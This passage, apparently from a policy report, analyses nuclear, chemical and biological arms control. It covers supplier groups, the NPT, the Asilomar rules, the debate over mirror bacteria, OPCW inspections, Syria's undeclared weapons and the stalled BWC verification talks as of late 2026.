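Seven of them met in London within a year: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The two sides of the Cold War cooperated because neither wanted more nuclear states. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its export guidelines in 1978. Under the guidelines, a member sells items on a common list only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on them and promises not to use them for explosives. Members should be especially reluctant to sell plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium.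 In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group added dual-use goods such as certain machine tools. It also began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not only on the goods it bought. The group now has 48 members. Its guidelines have no legal force of their own, so each government applies them through its export licences.

Enrichment is the obvious step for nuclear suppliers to restrict. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. By the standard formula for isotope separation, about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent is done by the time uranium reaches 5 percent, and more than 95 percent of it is done by 60 percent. A civilian enrichment plant therefore does most of the work of making bomb-grade uranium. Suppliers can offer a country reactor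 fuel while refusing to sell it the plant.

However, enrichment has become easier to hide. The wartime plants in Tennessee were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. Modern plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the heavier isotope from the lighter one, and a plant with enough of them to be useful can fit inside a mountain. Iran built such a plant at Fordow, although Western intelligence agencies found it before it opened.

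Security guarantees aim to reduce the demand for nuclear weapons rather than restrict the supply. The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan and South Korea, if necessary with nuclear weapons, so that they don't need their own. In South Korea, it used both its protection and limits on supply to stop a weapons programme. After the United States withdrew a division in 1971, President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a plutonium-separation plant from France. American officials warned him that he was risking the alliance and pressed France to drop the sale. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the plant in early 1976.

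Some security promises offer much less protection. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up about 1,900 strategic warheads that the Soviet Union had left on its territory. In return Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but none promised to fight for it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022. Ukraine never had full control over the warheads, so it might not have been able to use them to deter Russia. Even so, a government deciding whether to disarm would now be foolish to accept similar terms.

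### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that an American president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists them as Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. It cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Russia and the United States held 90 percent of these.

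Kennedy's figure is a poor baseline because he was arguing for a treaty to limit nuclear tests and describing what might happen if such efforts failed. A better baseline is the number of states that showed an interest in nuclear weapons. By common counts, about 30 have at least explored building them, and ten have built them. Nine still have them, and the tenth, South Africa, made six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991.

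Many other governments stopped earlier. Sweden abandoned its plans for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. South Korea and then Taiwan gave up theirs under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil began to inspect each other's nuclear plants in the early 1990s, and Libya renounced its programme in 2003. Belarus and Kazakhstan, like Ukraine, sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

The spread of nuclear weapons also slowed. Six states built them in the 25 years before the NPT took effect, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having them. Only four have done so in the 56 years since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The treaty may not explain all of the slowdown, because the richest and most determined states probably built theirs first.

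The worst failure of the supplier system began in the Netherlands, a supplier country. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked there in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which bought many of the parts separately from European firms. Export lists at the time covered complete plants better than individual components.

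Khan later turned this purchasing network into a sales business. He supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using middlemen in Dubai and Europe and a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya intercepted. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. The suppliers' rules had restrained governments and firms that applied for licences, but Khan dealt with people who did not. Libya bought thousands of parts and even plans for a bomb, but never ran a working enrichment plant.

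In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors detected a violation, but other countries failed to stop the weapons programme. The country joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992, whose samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Its neighbours and the United States had known about the danger for more than a decade, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire, and China was unwilling to let its ally collapse.

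Wasil and colleagues trace the Iranian dispute from its start in 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work. Inspectors found violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and extensive monitoring in return for relief. In 2018 the United States, the most powerful member of the group, withdrew and restored its own sanctions, even though inspectors were successfully verifying the deal. Iran at first kept to the limits, as IAEA reports confirmed, but began to exceed them as the pressure grew.

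### Why the number stayed low

Supply controls cannot explain the restraint of rich industrial countries. Japan has its own enrichment technology and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, or over 5,000 significant quantities. It has not built a bomb because its governments have chosen not to. Germany and the Netherlands could also have built one long ago.

American protection is a plausible explanation for all three, but not for Sweden and Switzerland, which gave up their nuclear weapons programs without a formal alliance with the United States. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that governments whose power depends on foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear weapons because pursuing them would scare off their partners. Her argument fits South Korea and Taiwan fairly well, but both also depended on American troops or arms, so it is hard to tell which dependence mattered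 more.

Building a bomb is difficult even without interference. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans argues that many programmes failed because political leaders bullied and mismanaged their scientists. Libya, which had plenty of money but little expertise, is a good example. If Hymans is right, the suppliers sometimes get credit for stopping projects that would have failed anyway.

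The effect of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is hard to measure because states that don't want nuclear weapons are the most likely to join. Members would therefore build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty did nothing. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and still found that membership made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their correction relies on observable features of states, so it can't directly account for a government's private intentions.

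Among the states that could have built nuclear weapons but did not, most held back because they had little desire for them. Export limits mattered more for countries such as Libya and Iraq, which wanted a bomb but lacked the industry to build one. The limits delayed states as determined as Pakistan and North Korea but did not stop them. The group of suppliers was unusually strong because one member, the United States, was a leading supplier, the main protector of the capable states and a market that few wanted to lose. Other groups of suppliers may not have such a member.

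### The position in late 2026

The number of nuclear states has not risen since 2006, but several of the agreements that helped keep it there are in trouble. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. Donald Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused. China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020.

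The end of New START left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. It weakened the promise to disarm, which is half of the NPT bargain, but it didn't give nuclear weapons to any new country.

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), but the declaration gives as much space to refined petroleum. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration sets out no steps toward limits. Xi Jinping's own statement did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which may be a sign of movement.

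Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. According to Geo News, drafters had already removed a direct call for talks to replace New START and any mention of North Korea's programme.

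The conference's president called this third failure "disastrous for this regime", which may be too pessimistic. The document needed unanimous agreement, so one unhappy member could block it, and the members' legal obligations have not changed. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that such meetings should not focus on regional disputes. But the Iranian dispute would be just as serious without the conference.

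Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a larger war in February 2026. Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by November 2026 inspectors could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. Iran had enriched it to 60 percent, so it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

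The leading states disagree about when inspections should resume. In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran readmit inspectors immediately. Russia and China joined Iran in saying that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). Because Russia and China hold vetoes, the referral is unlikely to lead to new sanctions from the council.

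Iran also says that its enemies use inspections as cover for military strikes. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings, though that sequence doesn't prove that the findings helped anyone choose targets. Iran's fear matches the problem in Coe and Vaynman's model, where information that proves compliance may also help an attacker. Other states may now wonder whether declaring a nuclear site makes it safer or more likely to be attacked.

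Some Iranian politicians want to leave the treaty. In October, a member of parliament said that ten withdrawal bills were under review, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak in *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*. The same article summarises the reply of Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, who thinks that leaving to build a bomb would invite further attacks before Iran had a credible deterrent. That is a strong reason to stay for now, but it depends on the threat of force and would be weaker for a state that could build a bomb quickly and secretly.

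### Asilomar and the rules for recombinant DNA

Biologists can restrain one another through their control of grants, jobs, publication and access to laboratories, but they have no military force or Security Council to back them. Their best-known attempt, a pause in recombinant DNA research, began in July 1974, when Paul Berg and other leading American scientists published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and cause cancer. Berg had already postponed an experiment of this kind.

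In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the research could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier work needed sealed cabinets or special rooms, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet.

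The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its federal grants, which gave the scientists' agreement some force without a treaty or a new law. If 20 laboratories could each do an experiment but all depended on the same three funders, only the funders' three decisions would matter. If each decision-maker had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly choosing to go ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would fall from 88 percent with 20 laboratories to 27 percent with three funders.

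The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money, though most followed them voluntarily. The guidelines also did not bind foreign governments. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building up a secret biological weapons programme that would use the new methods.

Recombinant DNA research is not known to have caused the kind of epidemic the scientists had feared. The precautions may have helped, but officials relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s onward without disaster, so the original danger was probably smaller than it had seemed. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that scientists can agree on rules than that the rules prevented a catastrophe. The agreement was also fairly easy to accept, because the pause was short, nearly everyone present wanted to get back to work, and many feared that Congress would impose stricter rules if they did nothing.

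### The call not to build mirror bacteria

A newer proposal, on mirror bacteria, goes further. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which are useful in research and might make good drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly.

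In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, that a whole mirror bacterium could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune defences recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to it. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it. Many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness, which might leave it less to eat, but some common ones have no handedness. If it could live on those, it might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants.

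Nobody can make such an organism yet, and the paper estimated that doing so was at least ten years away. It recommended that nobody try to build one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the paper, had been working toward a mirror cell herself but stopped.

Restraint is easier now than it will be later because few laboratories are capable of the work. Funders can refuse grants, universities can forbid the work, journals can decline to publish it, and chemical companies can watch for unusual orders of mirror-image ingredients. A scientist who wants recognition for the achievement has good reason to respect these limits.

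A military laboratory that doesn't publish has no such reason, and a rich private donor could replace a public funder. He Jiankui created gene-edited babies even though most scientists in his field thought nobody should try it yet. A Chinese court sent him to prison only afterwards, which would be too late with a mirror bacterium. The proposal also has to last while the number of capable laboratories grows, whereas Asilomar's pause had to last only until the conference.

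Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the cell's machine for making proteins, would help produce mirror drugs but would also be a major step toward a mirror bacterium. A ban on creating the bacterium would hardly affect researchers' work today. Banning the ribosome would be safer, but it would restrict more of their work, and fewer of them would support it.

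### The case for a small group, and its limits

A small group can agree faster than a large one. The nuclear suppliers first met within a year of India's test, and the Asilomar conference took place seven months after Berg's letter. If each government again has an independent 10 percent chance of rejecting a good rule, the original seven suppliers would all accept it 48 percent of the time, and today's 48 members less than 1 percent of the time. This calculation exaggerates the difference because real governments influence one another. But the group decides by consensus, and China alone has been able to keep India from joining.

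Quick agreement can also be a bad sign, because it may mean that the people who would have objected were absent. Hardly any members of the public took part at Asilomar, and the organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, held its own hearings on recombinant DNA research and temporarily stopped some of it. A group can answer this criticism by consulting more widely before it decides, though this takes longer. The delay seems acceptable when the group is setting laboratory rules, but less so when a dangerous shipment is about to leave port.

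Suppliers and funders have leverage because they control what others need. A supplier can refuse a sale without persuading the buyer, and a funder can stop a project without proving the scientist wrong. But those who hold this power usually exempt themselves from the rules they enforce. Jaswant Singh, a senior Indian politician, made this objection in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", an essay defending India's 1998 nuclear tests. Ten years later, the suppliers agreed to trade with India even though it had kept its bombs and left some of its reactors uninspected. Countries that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and complied with it had accepted stricter conditions for the same trade.

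Defenders of the NPT can reply that equal access to nuclear weapons would make everyone less safe, including the countries that now complain. Tabnak reports a version of this argument from Mousavian, who calls the treaty's double standards long-standing and serious but notes that most states without nuclear weapons still choose not to acquire them. The nuclear powers have also partly disarmed. The world had around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, more than five times as many as today. This defense was more persuasive while the numbers were still falling under binding limits. An unequal bargain can last if the weaker side keeps getting something from it, but since February the nuclear powers have had less progress on disarmament to offer.

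Countries outside these agreements are a more practical problem. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and Khan showed that a country outside the suppliers' group could become a supplier. The Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction to private groups and to control the relevant exports. The council's fifteen members were able to bind every country far faster than a treaty could have. But many states have been slow to carry out the resolution, and the council can't write export laws or train customs officers for them.

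Finally, a group keeps its power only as long as the bottleneck it controls lasts. The nuclear suppliers chose which exports to control when enriching uranium required a vast industrial plant, and centrifuges have already weakened the advantage this gave them. American limits on exports of advanced AI chips rely on a similar bottleneck. Refusing to sell a technology also gives the buyer a reason to learn to make it, as Pakistan did after France backed out of selling it a plutonium-separation plant in 1978. Suppliers can look for a new bottleneck when an old one fails, as they did when they added machine tools to their list in 1992. That may be impossible once a living organism has been released, because it can reproduce without a supplier.

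## Control by nearly all states: the chemical and biological weapons treaties

The materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons have always been available from more sources than those for nuclear weapons. Dozens of countries have a chemical industry that could make poison gas, and many more have laboratories that can grow bacteria. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, has restricted sales of some ingredients and equipment, which makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive. But a determined government can often find another seller or make the goods itself, so a lasting ban needs the cooperation of nearly every state.

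Governments first tried to ban only the use of these weapons. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, they promised not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war. They could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy joined and then used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. Iraq joined in 1931, used gas against Iran in the 1980s, and killed perhaps 5,000 people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988.

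Two later treaties also forbid states from developing, making or keeping the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, as Prior notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so comparing the two gives some idea of what verification adds.

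### How the chemical treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so chlorine is legal for treating water but illegal in a bomb. This definition automatically covers newly invented poisons, but inspectors who find a store of a common chemical have to work out what it is for.

A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and any plant that has made them since 1946. It must also report on its civilian industry. The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, from nerve agents with almost no peaceful use to substances that factories make in bulk. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks the declarations. Wasil and colleagues note that governments modelled the OPCW on the IAEA.

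OPCW inspectors visit factories routinely, but not often. Most declared plants handle only chemicals on the third list or unlisted ones. A country with n such plants has to accept at most this many visits to them each year:

visits = min(20, 3 + 0.05 × n)

A country with 100 of these plants gets at most 8 visits a year, so each plant is visited about once every 12 years on average. With 1,000 plants the limit is 20 visits a year, or about one per plant every 50 years. Plants that handle more dangerous chemicals get more attention. Routine visits help inspectors check whether a declaration is accurate, but they don't reveal a factory that a government has left out of it.

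Challenge inspections are meant to find those factories. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote (31 of its 41 members) within 12 hours. By contrast, a single permanent member of the Security Council can block action against a nuclear violator. To protect its other secrets, the accused state can cover equipment and put away papers, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before it must let them into the site. In Coe and Vaynman's model, there must be enough inspection to deter cheating but not enough to endanger the inspected state, and these rules are a compromise between those two limits.

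No member seems ever to have requested a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can claim to have been cleared. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. Chin and colleagues count as capacity only what a system will do, and by that standard challenge inspections, the treaty's strongest power, add little. They might still deter some cheating, since no government can be sure that its rivals will never request one.

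### Destroying 72,000 tonnes

Each member must destroy its own weapons at its own expense while OPCW inspectors watch. The treaty bans methods that armies once preferred, such as dumping the weapons at sea or burying them. The OPCW (2023) confirmed on 7 July 2023 that members had irreversibly destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, the United States had declared nearly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia about 40,000. Together, these made up about 97 percent of the declared total. The two countries had already signed an agreement in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, though it never took effect. They could therefore have eliminated most of the world's chemical weapons on their own. The treaty's other members mattered because many of them could have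 built new stockpiles, and each was more willing to do without if its neighbours did too.

The treaty originally gave Russia and the United States until 2007 to destroy their chemical weapons and allowed an extension to 2012, but Russia took until 2017 and the United States until 2023. Inspections let the other members see that the remaining weapons were waiting for destruction and that the work was continuing, whereas without inspectors the delay would have looked like cheating.

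The figure of 72,304 tonnes excludes any chemical weapons held by Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan, which remain outside the treaty. It also excludes those that Japan left in China at the end of the Second World War. Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them, the Chinese delegation complained in Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). The figure also excludes anything that members hid, including a good deal hidden by Syria.

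### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia also pressed President Bashar al-Assad's government to disarm. The government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. The treaty supplied the rules and the inspectors, but Syria disarmed because of pressure from two powerful states.

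The inspectors soon doubted that Syria had declared everything, because its documents and statements and the inspectors' samples did not match. Meanwhile, Syria's air force kept using chemical weapons. A sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government, and Russia then used its Security Council veto to end the investigators' mandate.

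In 2018 the treaty's members voted to let the OPCW name attackers, over Russian and Syrian objections. Its new team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine, and in 2021 the members took away Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member (Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*). They could do this because the treaty allows majority votes. But losing its vote at the OPCW probably mattered little to a government fighting to survive.

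Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government offered to help the inspectors. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites outside the 26 Syria had declared in 2013, according to the Associated Press (2026). Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, UN Geneva (2026) reported. Syria then added a production plant, two storage sites and the munitions to its declaration (Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). It regained its voting rights on 9 July.

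In August, OPCW inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs, which were classed as unfilled munitions, according to ThePrint. The search continues, and early in November inspectors found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA.

In 2023 the OPCW had declined to accept Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. The cache proves that it was right, but inspectors had not found the weapons despite ten years of suspicion. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the discovery followed the new government's promise to cooperate. Nobody had requested a challenge inspection. Assad might have refused one, but Syria would then at least have been in clear violation of the treaty, rather than in another dispute over its declaration.

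The treaty still limited what Assad could do. Losing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals left him with far less to use, and many of his later attacks relied on chlorine, which is less deadly than sarin. The war would probably have killed more people if he had kept his whole arsenal.

A powerful member is harder to punish. In November 2026, Britain told the other members that "the gravest threat to the Convention is Russia" (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026)). Britain accused Russia of a nerve-agent attack in England in 2018, of poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020 and very probably killing him with another poison in 2024, and of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The treaty allows police to use these agents but bans their use as a method of warfare. Russia denies the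 accusations. In 2023 the other members declined to re-elect Russia to the executive council, and in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026)). Although the treaty's rules cover nearly every state, punishment depends on which governments are willing to act.

### A biological ban without inspectors

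Governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention before the chemical weapons treaty because they negotiated it separately and left out inspections. Negotiators had first tried to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons separately. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and his government did not think anyone could verify a ban. The convention was ready for signature in April 1972.

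Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council. Governments also exchange information about their laboratories, but many don't take part, and nobody checks the information they send.

The treaty named the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States as its official custodians. Around 1973 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian medicine and vaccine organisation that worked on weapons. Biopreparat and military laboratories together made up the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

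In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some Western scientists found the Soviet story believable, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council. Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came only when people left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the army had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Wasil and colleagues point out that the programme had gone undetected under the treaty.

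The Biological Weapons Convention may even have made cheating more attractive to the Soviet Union, because the United States, its main rival, had closed its own programme. But Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If they did assume this, inspections of American laboratories might have done some good even if Soviet ones had stayed closed, because they would have given the United States a way to prove its compliance, which the convention did not provide.

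### Why the verification talks collapsed in 2001

After the Soviet collapse, members tried to add the missing inspections. In 1991 they asked experts to study the problem, and in 1995 they began to negotiate a binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to them, and allow investigations when another member suspected a violation.

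On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no revision would make it acceptable. American officials argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, since legitimate laboratories look much like illegitimate ones, but would expose commercial secrets and research on defences. If they were right, no arrangement could satisfy both limits in Coe and Vaynman's model. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke up without agreement.

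The Americans were right that a visit to a declared laboratory cannot reveal a hidden one, but routine visits under the chemical treaty are useful despite the same weakness. The United States also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had run secret projects to study biological threats, including one that built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called this work defensive, and it may well have been, but an inspector could reasonably have asked about it.

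Other governments also disliked parts of the draft. Some wanted the protocol to weaken the Australia Group's export controls, while the exporting countries wanted to keep them. After the United States refused, no other government had to show whether it would have signed.

### The talks in late 2026

The subject stayed off the agenda until 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group deals with verification and six other topics, including scientific advances and help for poorer members. It decides by consensus, so any of the 189 members can block a text. In recent sessions, only Iran and Russia have objected to the general direction of the talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a report by the analyst Richard Guthrie.

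CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that a session in December 2025 ended without a final report. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, at least informally. The talks are further from success than this figure suggests. Delegates can withdraw what they have accepted if the whole document fails, and in August several refused to confirm formally what they had accepted in private. The remaining text includes some of the hardest questions, such as how far states may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as still deeply contested.

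The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. In August an Italian ambassador who had helped create the group warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which covers only the use of weapons. Governments could therefore improve investigations of suspected attacks without reopening the argument about exports.

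Even if delegates succeeded completely in December, they would not create an inspectorate. The draft would set up one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation. On verification, delegates have been negotiating only what future discussions might cover. The review conference that must consider their report meets in 2027, 26 years after the last serious attempt at a protocol failed.

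### Why the two treaties diverged

Chemical weapons got inspectors partly because armies took them more seriously than biological weapons. The superpowers each held tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, and neither wanted to destroy its stockpile without seeing the other do the same. Most generals thought biological weapons were slow, unpredictable and a danger to their own troops. The American government had already given up its biological weapons without asking for anything in return, so it had less reason to insist on proof from others.

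A chemical arsenal is also easier to see than a biological one. An army that plans to fight a war with gas needs factories, bunkers and thousands of shells, all of which inspectors can count. Living organisms multiply, so a state can keep a small sample and produce a large quantity later, and until then it may have almost no stockpile to declare or destroy.

The chemical and drug industries also took different positions on inspections. American chemical companies helped work out the inspection rules for the chemical weapons treaty and urged the Senate to approve it in 1997. They had a commercial reason, because the treaty bars members from trading certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Drug and biotechnology companies had no such reason to accept inspections. A single strain of bacteria may hold years of expensive research, and an inspector could carry a sample away. During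 the talks on the protocol, American drug companies opposed routine visits.

Much biological equipment works equally well for vaccines and weapons, so inspectors would have to look closely at an industry full of unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in their "dead zone" for this reason. In the early 1990s, American, British and Russian experts visited one another's biological sites under a special agreement. The visits led to arguments about what the experts had seen, and ended within a few years.

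The biological treaty's early date explains why its 1972 text lacks inspections. Soviet leaders refused intrusive inspections then and accepted them only in the late 1980s, in time for the chemical treaty. But timing doesn't explain why talks on adding verification to the biological treaty collapsed in 2001, when the Cold War had been over for a decade and it was the United States that refused.

Inspecting biology is difficult but possible. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers in Iraq. They noticed that the country had imported far more of certain biological supplies than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors had several years and access to import records, and the threat of continued sanctions put pressure on Iraq. No government has offered to accept similar inspections.

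### Whether states gave up only what they did not need

A sceptic could say that verification had little to do with either result, because states renounced weapons that were no use to them. Gas caused only a small share of soldiers' deaths in the First World War, and masks and protective suits have since made it less effective against a prepared army. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive. This history fits fairly well with Trager's view that powerful states limit only what they can do without.

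Some weaker states have found chemical weapons useful. Iraq used gas against Iranian troops with considerable success. In Syria, Assad used it for years against civilians who had no masks, and he tried to keep some of his chemical weapons even after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt still refuses to join the convention while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Egypt apparently sees some value in keeping the option.

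Biological weapons are a stranger case because they seem to have been effective. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that they could affect very large areas, and the Soviet Union is unlikely to have spent so much on something worthless. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson advised Nixon's government that the United States did not need such weapons, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to get a cheap means of mass killing. On this argument, a nuclear power should renounce biological weapons because other countries might use them effectively.

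So low demand explains why the great powers were willing to negotiate, but not why most other states joined and complied. Guthrie gives the biological treaty much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. He may be right, though nuclear deterrence, disgust and practical difficulty also discouraged their spread, and nobody has found a good way to separate these causes. The evidence for the chemical treaty is stronger because inspectors watched the weapons being destroyed.

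### Aum Shinrikyo

Both treaties bind governments, but a private group can try to make these weapons too. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, made the most ambitious attempt so far. It had around 10,000 followers in Japan, property and businesses worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and some members with scientific degrees. Asahara predicted a catastrophic war and came to believe his movement should help bring it about.

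Aum started with biological weapons. Between 1990 and 1995 it repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody. The public learned of most of them only after the group's leaders were in prison.

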